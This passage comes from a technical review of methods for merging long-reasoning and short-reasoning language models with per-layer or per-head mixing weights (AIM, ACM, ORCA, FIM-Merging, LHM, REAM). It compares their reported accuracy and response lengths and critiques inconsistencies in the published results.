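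A single λ is too coarse if training for long reasoning affected layers differently. Suppose the change to layer 5 helps the model solve problems, while the change to layer 20 mostly makes it repeat itself. Lowering λ weakens both changes, and raising it keeps both. Separate layer weights could keep the change to layer 5 and undo the one to layer 20.

Layers seem to differ in how much their mixing weight affects accuracy. In *Outlier Matters*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then lowered the mixing weight in only some of the layers. This cut accuracy by as much as 40% in one group of layers but made little difference in another. They don't report the effect on response length for either group.

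Finding good layer weights by trial and error isn't practical. The 7B models have 28 layers, so trying only three values for each would mean testing about 23 trillion merges. Each method instead takes a quick measurement of every layer and converts it into a weight with a formula. The measurements capture how active a layer is, how similar it is in the two models, or how easily a change disrupts it. None of them measures response length, so the merged model has to be tested to see whether they also identify the layers that make responses long.

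### Methods that use activations

Activations are the numbers a layer outputs while the model processes text. Researchers collect them by running a small set of examples, called the calibration data, through one or both models.

AIM (activation-informed merging) uses only the short-reasoning model's activations. It finds the parts of each layer that respond most strongly and changes the weights there less than elsewhere, to preserve what the short-reasoning model already does. It works as an addition to other merging methods, such as TIES. Zhu and colleagues timed it at 210 seconds for a 7B merge.

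Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models*, object that AIM ignores the long-reasoning model's activations. Their own method, ACM, compares the two models:

1. Sort the roughly 1,000 questions of the s1K dataset into 20 groups, and draw a tenth of them evenly from the groups.
2. Run these examples through both models and record each layer's activations.
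3. For each layer, compute the mutual information I between the two sets of activations. This is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
4. Convert it to a layer weight with the formula below, where t is a setting that the team fixed at 0.7.

layer weight = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−t × I))

A layer where the two models behave alike gets a low weight, assuming the long-reasoning version has little to add there. That is plausible, but the choice of version also matters less in such a layer. ACM needs no gradients, so it takes a few hundred forward passes at most.

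The resulting weights may be close to uniform. Yao and colleagues found mutual information of about 4 in the embedding and output matrices and about 2.5 in the layers between them. They subtract a maximum value before applying the formula. If that maximum is 4, the embedding and output matrices get a weight of 0.5 and everything else gets about 0.74, which is nearly the same as interpolating the whole model at λ = 0.74.

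ACM also doesn't always apply the rule in the same direction. When the team merged three Llama models for mathematics, code and general use, they set t to −1.8. A negative t reverses the formula, giving higher weights to layers in which the models behave alike. With this setting, ACM improved average accuracy over task arithmetic and TIES by about 0.1 points.

### ORCA and outlier activations

Zhu and colleagues' method, ORCA, relies on outliers, which they define as activations more than five times the average size. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, outliers are rare overall but more common in the first and last layers than in the middle. Lowering the mixing weight did the most damage in these outlier-rich layers. ORCA has three parts.

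**Alignment.** The long-reasoning model produces larger outliers than the short-reasoning model on the same text. ORCA therefore shrinks the long-reasoning weights before merging, dividing each matrix by

s = √(largest long-reasoning weight / largest short-reasoning weight)

with both weights taken as absolute values. If the largest long-reasoning weight is 1.21 times the other, s is 1.1 and the whole matrix shrinks by 9%.

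**Layer weights.** ORCA measures the share of outliers D in each layer on 128 examples from s1K, rescales it to a score r between 0 and 1, and shifts the overall λ up or down:

r = (D − lowest D) / (highest D − lowest D)

layer weight = λ + 0.2 × (r − average r)

Here is the formula at λ = 0.7 for an invented network of four layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
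| Share of outliers | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Score r | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Layer weight | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

ORCA keeps the average layer weight at 0.7, so it is easier to compare with a single λ than methods that also change the average.

ORCA adjusts the mix for each input while the model is answering. At three points in the network, it picks the quarter of the tokens with the largest activations, sends them ahead through the next few layers, counts outliers again and remixes those layers. Zhu and colleagues report only 2.7% extra delay per input. But because the mix changes with each input, the server has to keep both sets of weights available and probably can't process questions from different users in one batch.

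Measuring outliers took the team about 30 seconds for the 7B pair, and computing the alignment factors took 3.

### Methods that use gradients and curvature

Sens-Merging computes gradients on calibration data to measure how sensitive each part of the network is, and sets the merging weights accordingly. A gradient measures how much the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. Computing gradients takes backward passes as well as forward ones, so Sens-Merging needs more memory and time than ACM. It also needs tuning for each model. Yao and colleagues report that good values of one setting range from 1 to 6 across models, and good values of another from 0.4 to 0.8.

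Curvature goes one step further and measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. Where the loss surface is flat, a layer can move a long way without harm, and where it is sharply curved, even a small step can raise the loss a lot. Xia uses this idea in FIM-Merging and backs it with a proof. Let α be the share of the long-reasoning model, δ the task vector and H the curvature of the model's output. A merged model's output then differs from the straight-line mix of its parents' outputs by at most

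α(1 − α)/2 × |δ|² × (largest |H| on the line between the parents)

Computing H directly is too expensive, so Xia substitutes the average squared gradient, a standard estimate called the diagonal Fisher information. The method takes it from the short-reasoning model on eight sequences of 64 random tokens, so it needs no calibration data. Xia puts the cost at 20 to 30 minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7B model. For each layer, the calculation runs as follows:

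1. Multiply the Fisher value by the squared size of the task vector, and take the logarithm to get a score.
2. Subtract the highest score of any layer, and divide by the range of the scores. The result u lies between −1 and 0.
3. Set the layer weight to 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Fisher value of the first layer is 1,700 times that of layer 25. But whatever the spread, the final step gives the most sensitive layer a weight of 0.5 and the least sensitive a weight of 0.73.

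That outcome doesn't follow from the proof. The factor α(1 − α) is zero at both α = 0 and α = 1 and largest at 0.5, so the formula gives the most sensitive layer the value at which the bound is loosest. A method could tighten the bound by moving that layer towards either parent. The bound also limits how far outputs stray from a straight line, which isn't the same as accuracy. And the argument that Fisher information approximates curvature applies to text like the model's training data, where training has already brought the loss close to a minimum, not to strings of random tokens.

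One of Xia's experiments also counts against the theory. At 1.5B parameters, scoring layers by Fisher information alone gave 82.4% on MATH500, while the full product required by the proof gave 74.9%. Xia describes the two versions as comparable and uses the product.

### The same score with the opposite conclusion

LHM, the method in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, scores layers in almost the same way, multiplying curvature by the squared size of the task vector. It estimates curvature by the trace of the Hessian A, which is the sum of the curvature matrix's diagonal entries. To avoid computing all of A, it draws vectors v with random entries of +1 and −1 and averages the products vᵀAv. For a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3, so the average is 5, which equals the trace. LHM uses 16 such vectors and 32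 sequences of random tokens, and the estimate takes under 40 seconds for a 7B model on one A100 GPU.

The two methods then use the score in opposite ways. FIM-Merging gives sensitive layers low weights, which keeps them closer to the short-reasoning model. LHM gives them high weights, on the assumption that they are critical for reasoning. LHM's derivation doesn't support this choice. It estimates how much the loss rises as a layer moves away from the short-reasoning model, and a high weight moves the layer further away. The symmetric bound in Xia's proof is compatible with either choice.

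FIM-Merging gives the early layers low weights, while ORCA and LHM give the first and last layers high ones. All three report gains over a single λ on the same two 7B models. If opposite settings both help, some of the improvement must have another cause, such as a change in the average mixing weight, each method's extra steps, or chance.

LHM also misses its own target for the average weight. With r again a score between 0 and 1, its formula is

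layer weight = target + 0.15 × (2r − 1 − average r)

Averaged over all layers, this comes to the target minus 0.15 × (1 − average r). If most layers have low scores and r averages 0.2, a target of 0.5 gives an actual average of 0.38. The appendix derives this shift correctly but describes it as negligible. However, LHM chooses its target from 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the shift can be larger than the 0.1 gap between candidates. Subtracting twice the average of r and dropping the 1 would remove the shift.

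### Headline claims from FIM-Merging and LHM

The LHM abstract reports an accuracy gain of over 4% and responses up to 93.1% shorter than the long-reasoning model's, but these figures come from different merges. In the main 1.5B results, the best version scores 48.8% on average and uses 2,126 tokens, 60% fewer than the long-reasoning model's 5,276. The 93.1% comes from a separate run with the target set to 0.3. It implies responses of about 364 tokens, a third as long as the short-reasoning model's 1,088. According to the main text, that merge is about as accurate as the short-reasoning model.

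The accuracy gain has problems as well. LHM's claimed lead over ACM-TIES (ACM combined with TIES) is 4.2 points. The table gives ACM-TIES an average of 43.6%, which would make the lead 5.2 points, but that method's six scores average 44.8%, which would make it 4.0. The scores are also unusually orderly. Accuracy rises or stays level on all six tests at every step from AIM to ACM-TIES to ORCA and through the three versions of LHM. In the ORCA and ACM papers, the ranking of methods changes from test to test.

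The last column of LHM's 7B table is labeled as an average over six tests, but the printed averages match the three tests shown, GSM8K, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The table has no AIME result at this size. The scores for the other methods exactly match those in the ORCA paper, so they probably come from there. If so, LHM's 1.8-point lead over ORCA is based on scores from two different test setups. Until someone reproduces LHM's results, they are weak evidence for giving each layer its own weight.

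Xia reports a similarly large cut for FIM-TIES, which uses FIM-Merging's layer weights in a modified version of TIES. The 1.5B merge scores 47.3% and averages 411 tokens, about 93% fewer than the long-reasoning model, which scores 41.0% with 5,671 tokens. The short-reasoning model averages 643 tokens, and an ordinary TIES merge of the same pair averages 1,377. A merge can produce shorter outputs than its short-reasoning parent because a pretrained model sometimes keeps writing after it has given an answer. But this merge would also be six points more accurate than its long-reasoning parent, and Xia gives no lengths for individual tests that might explain how.

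At 7B, FIM-TIES scores 90.2% on MATH500, against 84.0% for ACM-TIES and 87.4% for the long-reasoning model. Xia gives no response lengths for this size, and the merged model could have written as much as the long-reasoning model, so the score doesn't show that merging shortened the reasoning. The claim to the best results on five of six tests is also somewhat overstated, because two of the five are ties and ordinary TIES scores higher on College Math, at 41.9% against 40.7%.

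FIM-TIES trails ACM-TIES on AIME. Xia's main table lists its score as 26.7%, but a later table lists 23.3% for what appears to be the same setting. FIM-TIES overtakes ACM-TIES only when it takes a majority vote over 16 answers to each question while ACM-TIES answers once. Generating 16 answers uses about 16 times as many tokens as generating one.

### How much of the gain comes from AIME

The table below compares the 7B results. All the merges combine Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The FIM rows are from Xia, and the rest are from Yao and colleagues, whose scores Xia uses for comparison. "TA" stands for task arithmetic. The averages without AIME and the overall averages in the FIM rows are calculated from the published scores.

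| Method | Average, six tests | Average without AIME | AIME problems solved | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 54.5 | 60.8 | 7 | – |
| Task arithmetic | 53.5 | 60.2 | 6 | −48.7% |
| ACM-TA | 55.5 | 60.0 | 10 | −47.4% |
| FIM-TA | 54.2 | 59.7 | 8 | not reported |
| TIES | 54.8 | 59.1 | 10 | −53.0% |
| ACM-TIES | 55.8 | 60.3 | 10 | −55.3% |
| FIM-TIES | 56.6 | 62.6 | 8 | not reported |
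| AIM | 55.0 | 60.7 | 8 | −55.3% |
| Sens-Merging | 55.0 | 60.0 | 9 | −49.4% |

Task arithmetic here is probably equivalent to interpolation at λ = 0.7, so the two rows below it, ACM-TA and FIM-TA, are the closest to a direct test of layer weights. On average, ACM-TA scores two points higher than task arithmetic, and FIM-TA scores 0.7 points higher. Both leads come entirely from AIME, where ACM-TA solved four more problems and FIM-TA two more. Both score slightly below task arithmetic on the other five tests, which have more than 5,500 problems in total.

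ACM does better in combination with TIES, where it adds 1.2 points outside AIME and shortens responses a little more. AIM also looks good in this table. It almost matches the long-reasoning model's accuracy outside AIME with less than half the tokens. FIM-TIES has the highest accuracy, but it makes several other changes to TIES. It keeps 40% of the task vector at 7B, weakens the merge in one type of matrix by a further 30%, and rescales layers whose output has changed by more than 5%. Xia used GSM8K and AIME, two of the six tests in the final results, to compare how much of the task vector to keep.

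Zhu and colleagues tested the same pair with their own setup. The averages without AIME and the changes in length are again calculated from their scores.

| Method | Average, six tests | Average without AIME | AIME problems solved | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 58.3 | 61.3 | 13 | – |
| Task arithmetic | 53.6 | 59.7 | 7 | −54% |
| ORCA with TA | 55.7 | 60.8 | 9 | −57% |
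| TIES | 54.5 | 59.4 | 9 | −55% |
| ORCA with TIES | 56.3 | 61.6 | 9 | −58% |
| AIM with TIES | 54.9 | 61.8 | 6 | −49% |
| ORCA with AIM | 57.4 | 62.2 | 10 | −56% |

ORCA saves about 55%, but task arithmetic already saves 54%, so ORCA mostly adds accuracy. The improvement over TIES is the most convincing, because both merges solved nine AIME problems, so the whole gain comes from the larger tests. When ORCA is combined with AIM, by contrast, about 2.2 points of its 2.5-point gain come from four extra AIME problems.

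These results include all three parts of ORCA. When the team added one part at a time, average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points with the layer weights, 1.2 with alignment and 0.6 with the adjustment for each input.

### Larger models and other families

Layer weights haven't solved the difficulty of shortening larger models' reasoning. At 14B, Yao and colleagues averaged scores over three mathematics tests and one coding test. Task arithmetic scored 69.1% and saved 11% of the tokens. ACM-TA scored 73.3%, about the same as the long-reasoning model's 73.0%, but saved only 3%. The team also got higher accuracy and longer responses at 14B by raising a single mixing weight, so ACM may simply have made the merged model more like the long-reasoning model. At 32B, ACM-TA saved 20% and scored 4.2 points below the long-reasoning model, half a point better than task arithmetic.

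Yao and colleagues' 14B data also conflict with an earlier result on reflection. In the Huawei study, merging seemed to create reflection on GSM8K, with 861 reflective responses from the task arithmetic merge and 24 from its long-reasoning parent. Yao and colleagues give the same 861 for the merge but 678 for the parent. If 678 is right, merging increased reflection only moderately. However, their table also has at least one error, since it lists 572 reflective responses for MATH500, which has only 500 problems.

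Zhu and colleagues had more success merging three 32B models: Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek's distilled model and QwQ-32B. On GSM8K, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, ORCA with AIM stayed within half a point of the DeepSeek model or beat it, and its responses were 23% shorter on average. Plain task arithmetic shortened responses by only about 1%. AIM without ORCA shortened them by 18%, so most of the combined method's advantage here came from AIM.

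The Llama results are less useful because the pair wasn't worth merging for two of the three tests. The short-reasoning model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 83.1% on GSM8K and 22.1% on Minerva Math. The long-reasoning model scored 73.1% and 13.2%, and used more than twice as many tokens on GSM8K. Every merge scored lower than the short-reasoning model on both tests. On OlympiadBench the best merges reached 23.3%, above both parents, but running both parents first would have ruled out this pair.

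### Sensitivity to calibration data

A layer weight that depends on calibration data can change with the sample, and the published results give some reason to worry. The Huawei study reports an average of 56.4% for Sens-Merging at 7B, while Yao and colleagues report 55.0% for the same method and models. At 1.5B the gap is much wider:

| Sens-Merging at 1.5B | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME problems solved |
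|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei study | 81.3%, 340 tokens | 69.8%, 853 tokens | 5 |
| Yao and colleagues | 71.3%, 720 tokens | 63.8%, 1,611 tokens | 4 |

The two teams overlap, and Yao and colleagues used the Huawei study's settings. Task arithmetic, which needs no calibration data, has the same scores in both papers. A different calibration sample would explain the pattern, though neither team tested this. An undocumented code change could also explain it. Whatever the cause, a ten-point change on GSM8K is larger than any difference between these methods at 7B.

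AIM's reported average at 1.5B is even worse, at 21.8%, but this figure is probably wrong. Yao and colleagues list the same scores for AIM as for the short-reasoning model on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and College Math, even though the response lengths differ. Someone may have copied the scores from the wrong row.

Using random tokens avoids having to choose a dataset. Xia repeated the 1.5B merge with four random seeds, and the scores on each test had a standard deviation below 0.3 points, which shows that the result doesn't depend on which random tokens the method draws. These repeats don't test whether random tokens rank the layers as real reasoning text would. Xia claims that the two rankings agree closely and cites the ablation study, but that study doesn't compare them.

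The ORCA experiments are more reassuring. Zhu and colleagues found that the distribution of outliers varies greatly between inputs, so they adjust the weights for every question. But this raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Layer weights that are somewhat off for a given question don't seem to lower accuracy much, at least when they stay as close to λ as ORCA's do.

Anyone who uses a calibrated method should draw two or three different calibration samples, make a merge from each, and compare the merges on the same questions. The extra merges take minutes with AIM or ACM. If the results differ by more than the sampling error, the method's advantage on that pair of models isn't reliable.

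### Weighting single attention heads

The attention part of each layer has several heads, each of which separately selects the earlier tokens it draws information from. If heads in the same layer have different functions, a single weight for the whole layer is too coarse. Le, Yin and colleagues (2026) give each head its own weight in *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*.

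Their task is to predict how many stars, from 1 to 5, a user will give a book, a piece of music or a business. The long-reasoning model analyses the user, then the item, then how well they match, and finally gives a rating. The short-reasoning model gives only the rating. Both have 3 billion weights and come from the Qwen2.5 family. The team's method, REAM, keeps the long-reasoning model at full strength and adds part of the short-reasoning model's task vector to it. To decide how much each head can take, it runs 500 correctly answered examples through the long-reasoning model and measures three things:

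- **Retrieval:** how often the head attends most strongly to a word in the user or item information that the model then writes.
- **Link to the conclusion:** how much of the head's attention goes to the analysis of the match while the model writes the rating.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the loss is likely to rise if the head changes, estimated from Fisher information and the size of the change.

REAM combines these into a risk score for each head:

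risk = e^(γ × (retrieval + link)) × sensitivity

The constant γ sets how strongly the retrieval and link scores count. REAM then adds as much of the short-reasoning model as it can without exceeding a total risk budget. If w is the size of the short-reasoning model's change to a head, the best weight for that head is

head weight = w / (2μ × risk)

up to a fixed maximum, with μ chosen so that the merge uses up the budget. The feed-forward part of each layer gets the average weight of its heads, except in the last six layers, where REAM leaves it unchanged.

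The table gives the mean absolute error of the ratings, in stars, and the average number of tokens. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Amazon Book | Yelp | Amazon Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 0.665, 314 | 0.777, 315 | 0.543, 344 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.674, 253 | 0.772, 256 | 0.561, 269 |
| AIM with task arithmetic | 0.681, 260 | 0.774, 262 | 0.568, 281 |
| ACM with task arithmetic | 0.693, 283 | 0.799, 290 | 0.587, 305 |
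| REAM | 0.634, 237 | 0.756, 258 | 0.535, 271 |

REAM cuts output length by 24.3% on Amazon Book, 17.9% on Yelp and 21.1% on Amazon Music, with slightly smaller errors than the long-reasoning model. It clearly beats task arithmetic only on Amazon Book. On the other two datasets, task arithmetic's outputs are two tokens shorter, and the 95% confidence intervals for the errors overlap.

There is good evidence that the heads REAM protects matter. When Le and colleagues disabled the 5% of heads with the highest retrieval scores, the loss rose 5 to 12 times as much as when they disabled the same number of random heads. The top heads were also largely the same for all three datasets. But REAM didn't outperform simpler merging on every model. With a pair made from Llama-3.2-3B on Yelp, task arithmetic had a smaller mean error than REAM, 0.727 against 0.777, and used three fewer tokens, although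 REAM did better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. The responses in these tests are short and follow a fixed outline, so a 24% saving on them is weak evidence for a similar saving on competition mathematics.

### Layer weights against a well-tuned λ

The Hong Kong study, in which a single λ of 0.8 performed best, didn't test AIM, Sens-Merging, ACM or any of the later methods that set weights by layer. The developers of those methods mostly compared them with task arithmetic at one fixed setting. A fair test would try several average mixing weights for both approaches and compare accuracy at equal output length.

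The closest thing to a controlled experiment is in the ORCA paper. Zhu and colleagues kept task arithmetic and changed only how the mixing weight varied across the layers:

| Layer weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 53.6 |
| Rising from first to last layer | 45.6 |
| Falling from first to last layer | 47.2 |
| Random | 52.7 |
| ORCA's outlier formula | 54.9 |

Poorly chosen layer weights hurt a merge far more than well-chosen ones help it. The outlier formula adds 1.3 points to a uniform merge, and even random weights lose less than one point. If the 1.3-point gain came from AIME alone, two or three problems would account for it. The team doesn't report response lengths for this comparison or say whether another uniform λ would have done as well.

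In independent tests, AIM and ACM improved scores in mathematics, but this advantage did not carry over to recommendation. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematics tests, ACM with task arithmetic scored 1.4 points above plain task arithmetic, and AIM with TIES scored 0.4 points above plain TIES, both with longer responses. On all three of Le and colleagues' recommender datasets, plain task arithmetic had a smaller mean error and shorter responses than either method. The differences in error were small, and AIM did slightly better on the measure that penalises large errors.

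The single-λ merges that Iacobelli and colleagues found by evolutionary search are a useful comparison for mathematics at 7B, since they used the same two models and six tests. The teams measured different scores for the long-reasoning model, so the table gives each merge's accuracy relative to the score its own team measured for that model.

| Merge | Accuracy compared with the long-reasoning model | Change in tokens |
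|---|---|---|
| Single λ, most accurate | +0.4 | −39% |
| Single λ, intermediate | −0.8 | −58% |
| ORCA with AIM | −0.9 | −56% |
| ORCA with TIES | −2.0 | −58% |
| ACM-TIES | +1.3 | −55% |

A well-chosen single λ does about as well as the best ORCA merge, and both lose three AIME problems. ACM-TIES looks better than both, but its long-reasoning parent solved only 7 AIME problems in the ACM-TIES test, versus 13 in the ORCA tests. The token cap in the ACM-TIES test probably cut off many of the parent's attempts, and it would have affected merges with shorter responses less. Without AIME, ACM-TIES scores half a point below its parent.

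Computing layer weights takes minutes, far less than an evolutionary search. But most of the methods still require choosing an overall mixing weight, λ, and trying five or six values of λ also takes much less compute than the search. On present evidence, it makes sense to tune λ first and then try ORCA's fixed layer weights around the best value. They keep the same average weight, take half a minute to compute and need no changes to the software that runs the model. They are worth keeping only if they beat the single λ at the same response length on a few hundred fresh questions.

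## Merging only some layers, and what it shows about where long reasoning sits

The methods that weight each layer separately start from an indirect measurement, such as how active a layer is. Merging only some layers and testing the result is a more direct way to find out which ones matter. The Hong Kong study did this with the two Qwen3-4B specialists and concluded that the long-reasoning model's way of thinking is mostly in the middle and later layers, but the results support a weaker conclusion.

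### Merging one third at a time

The researchers divided the model's 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, into three blocks of 12 and interpolated with λ = 0.8 in one block or two neighbouring blocks at a time. All other layers kept the Instruct model's weights. They ran each merged model 64 times on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Vote@64 in the table below is the share of problems for which the most frequent of the 64 answers is correct.

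| Merged layers | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Pass@64 | Vote@64 | Tokens | Think-tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (short-reasoning model) | 46.6 | 68.4 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 15,097 | 0.0 |
| First third (0–11) | 42.5 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 32,151 | 0.0 |
| Middle third (12–23) | 54.7 | 78.1 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 20,679 | 10.6 |
| Last third (24–35) | 51.4 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 14,987 | 31.2 |
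| First two thirds (0–23) | 59.1 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 18,044 | 48.1 |
| Last two thirds (12–35) | 69.5 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 13,159 | 100.0 |
| All layers (0–35) | 80.5 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 17,574 | 99.9 |
| Long-reasoning model, unmerged | 80.4 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 22,813 | 99.9 |

Merging only the last two thirds of the layers makes every response close its thinking with a tag and raises accuracy by 23 points. In the table, about 600 of the 1,920 responces contain the tag when only the last third is merged, and about 200 do when only the middle third is merged. This contradicts the paper's statement that merging any single third "fails to induce any thinking behavior".

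Merging only the first third lowers accuracy by four points and makes responses more than twice as long as the Instruct model's and 41% longer than the long-reasoning model's. None of the responses contains a closing tag. They average 32,151 tokens, but most were probably not cut off at the common limit of 32,768, because the cap in the Hong Kong researchers' slides is 80,000. A minority of very long responses could explain the average, which would be about 31,300 if three quarters of the responses were as long as the Instruct model's and the rest reached the cap. The merged model still solves 24 problems at least once, one more than the Instruct model, but its most frequent answer is correct for only 15 problems instead of 19.

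The first third of the layers does have something to do with long reasoning. The next table shows how adding each third to the merge changes accuracy (in points) and average length (in tokens), depending on which other layers are already merged.

| Third added | To the Instruct model | To one other merged third | To both other merged thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4.1, +17,054 | Middle: +4.4, −2,635 | +11.0, +4,415 |
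| Middle | +8.1, +5,582 | First: +16.6, −14,107; last: +18.1, −1,828 | not tested |
| Last | +4.8, −110 | Middle: +14.8, −7,520 | +21.4, −470 |

Merging each third of the layers helps accuracy more when more of the other layers are already merged. The effects of merging each third alone add up to 8.8 points, but merging all three together gains 33.9. Merging the first third alone lowers accuracy by four points, while merging it after the other two raises accuracy by eleven. This makes sense if the layers learned to work together. In the long-reasoning model, training adjusted layer 12 to the output of that model's layer 11, and the Instruct model's layer 11 produces slightly different output. There is therefore no single figure for how much of the reasoning is in the first third, because its effect depends on which other layers are merged.

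Early and late layers seem to affect response length differently. Adding the last third raises accuracy in every case and never makes responses longer. Adding the first third to the other two raises accuracy by 11 points but lengthens responses by about 4,400 tokens. On this pair, the later layers may help the model finish reasoning, while the earlier ones may affect how much it explores. That would be useful for shortening reasoning, but the evidence comes from only a handful of merges. It also doesn't fit the 7B DeepSeek pair, where Zhu and colleagues found that layer weights rising from the first layer to the last gave an average accuracy eight points lower than a uniform merge.

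### Merges with the same average mixing weight

Merging two thirds of the layers at λ = 0.8 gives an average mixing weight of only 0.53 across all 36 layers, so the result contains less of the long-reasoning model than a merge of every layer at the same λ. To see whether it matters which layers are merged, we should compare this merge with uniform merges of a similar average weight from the study's sweep over λ.

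| Merge | Average mixing weight | Accuracy | Tokens | Think-tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two thirds at 0.8 | 0.53 | 59.1 | 18,044 | 48.1 |
| Last two thirds at 0.8 | 0.53 | 69.5 | 13,159 | 100.0 |
| All layers at 0.5 | 0.50 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 59.6 |
| All layers at 0.55 | 0.55 | 67.6 | 11,634 | 91.6 |
| All layers at 0.6 | 0.60 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 100.0 |

The choice of layers matters. At the same average weight, merging the last two thirds of the layers (12 to 35) scores ten points higher than merging the first two thirds and uses 27% fewer tokens. But it scores only slightly higher than a uniform merge with a similar average weight, and its responses are longer than the uniform merge's. If long reasoning were stored almost entirely in layers 12 to 35, concentrating the merge there should have a clearer advantage.

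The single thirds have an average mixing weight of 0.27. Uniform merges at 0.2 and 0.4 score 52.2% and 55.8%, so merging only the middle third (54.7%) or the last third (51.4%) is about as accurate as a weak merge of the whole network. But merging the last third produces a think tag in 31% of responses, while uniform merges produce almost none up to λ = 0.4. The last layers are closest to the choice of the next token, so changing them may be an efficient way to make the model write the tag without improving its reasoning much. Earlier layers also have this effect, since merging the first two thirds and leaving the last third unchanged produces a tag in 48% of responses.

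These results give no reason to merge only some layers if the goal is a model with shorter reasoning. A uniform merge at 0.6 is 1.5 points more accurate than merging the last two thirds of the layers at 0.8, and its outputs are slightly shorter. Re-running the test could change accuracy by about that much, so the main reason to prefer the uniform merge is that it is simpler.

### Feed-forward and attention weights

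The Hong Kong researchers also divided the network by type of weight. They merged at λ = 0.8 again, but kept either all of the Instruct model's feed-forward weights or all of its attention weights unchanged.

| Merged parts | Think-tag rate on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward | 99.95% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.90% |
| Attention only | 0.68% |

The closing tag almost disappears without the long-reasoning model's feed-forward weights. If its attention weights are left out instead, the tag stays but accuracy falls from 80.5% to 71.5%. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward weights produce step-by-step reasoning and the attention weights provide the knowledge needed to reason correctly.

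The first half of that conclusion is reasonable as a statement about the tag. But feed-forward matrices usually make up most of a layer's weights, so leaving them out removes far more of the long-reasoning model than leaving out attention does. Uniform merges with a low λ rarely produce the tag either. A fairer comparison would merge the attention parts together with an equal number of feed-forward weights, or adjust λ so that both versions move the same distance from the Instruct model.

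The second half isn't fully supported by the evidence. A long solution depends on attention to earlier tokens at every step, for example when the model reuses an intermediate result from 5,000 tokens earlier. If the Instruct model's attention is less suited to very long texts, accuracy would fall even if both models had the same mathematical knowledge. The test doesn't measure knowledge separately, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

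### Two layer maps that disagree

Other merging papers include maps that score every layer without merging each one separately. Two of these maps highlight different parts of the network.

Yang and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the short-reasoning and long-reasoning models' weights in each layer. The distance peaks in middle-to-deep layers, which they take as a sign that training encoded long reasoning through targeted changes there rather than a shift across the whole network. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* reports that the sensitivity score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B peaks in the first and last of the 28 layers, and calls those layers "reasoning-critical".

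The maps don't contradict each other, because they measure different quantities. The first covers only how far the weights moved. The second multiplies the squared distance by an estimate of how sharply the loss curves, so a small change in a delicate layer can outrank a large change in a robust one. Here are two invented layers:

| | Distance | Curvature | Sensitivity score (curvature × distance²) |
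|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle layer | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The middle layer ranks first by distance, but the early layer ranks first by sensitivity. The maps may also describe different models, because Yang and colleagues worked with both the Qwen3-4B pair and the 7B DeepSeek pair and don't specify in their discussion of the map which pair it shows.

Neither map shows where long reasoning sits. The distance map includes every change from training, even changes to style or formatting and changes that have no effect. Distance also grows with the size of a layer's weights unless one divides by that size, and a peak in some layers doesn't mean the others stayed the same. The sensitivity map relies on a curvature estimate from random tokens, which contain no reasoning, so it can show at most which layers are easy to disturb.

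The sensitivity paper includes a more direct test. Accuracy fell more when the mixing weight was lowered by 0.2 in high-scoring layers than in low-scoring ones. Zhu and colleagues found something similar for the layers with the most outlier activations, which were also near the two ends of the network. These results fit the eleven points that the first third adds to the Qwen3-4B merge. But disturbing a layer may lower accuracy simply because the rest of the network depends on it. For example, damage to the first layers affects all later ones, whatever the task.

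### Grafting layers in other model families

The best independent evidence on where long reasoning sits comes from Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They used six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set had a pretrained, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning-trained model with the same architecture.

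Their method for finding the relevant layers comes from research on brain scans:

1. Run the pretrained and the reasoning-trained model on the same mathematics problems and record activations at 11 points in every layer.
2. Within each model, compute how similar the activations at each point are to those at every other point.
3. Reduce this grid of similarities to one coordinate per point, so that points with similar relationships to the rest of the network get similar coordinates.
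4. Align the two models' coordinates, average them within each layer, and take the difference:

displacement = |reasoning-trained coordinate − pretrained coordinate|

Large displacement means a layer's role relative to the other layers has changed. Lee and colleagues used 87 problems from MATH500 to pick one continuous block of high-displacement layers in each set. The blocks cover 15% to 35% of the network. Average displacement inside a block is only 1.3 to 2.7 times the average outside it.

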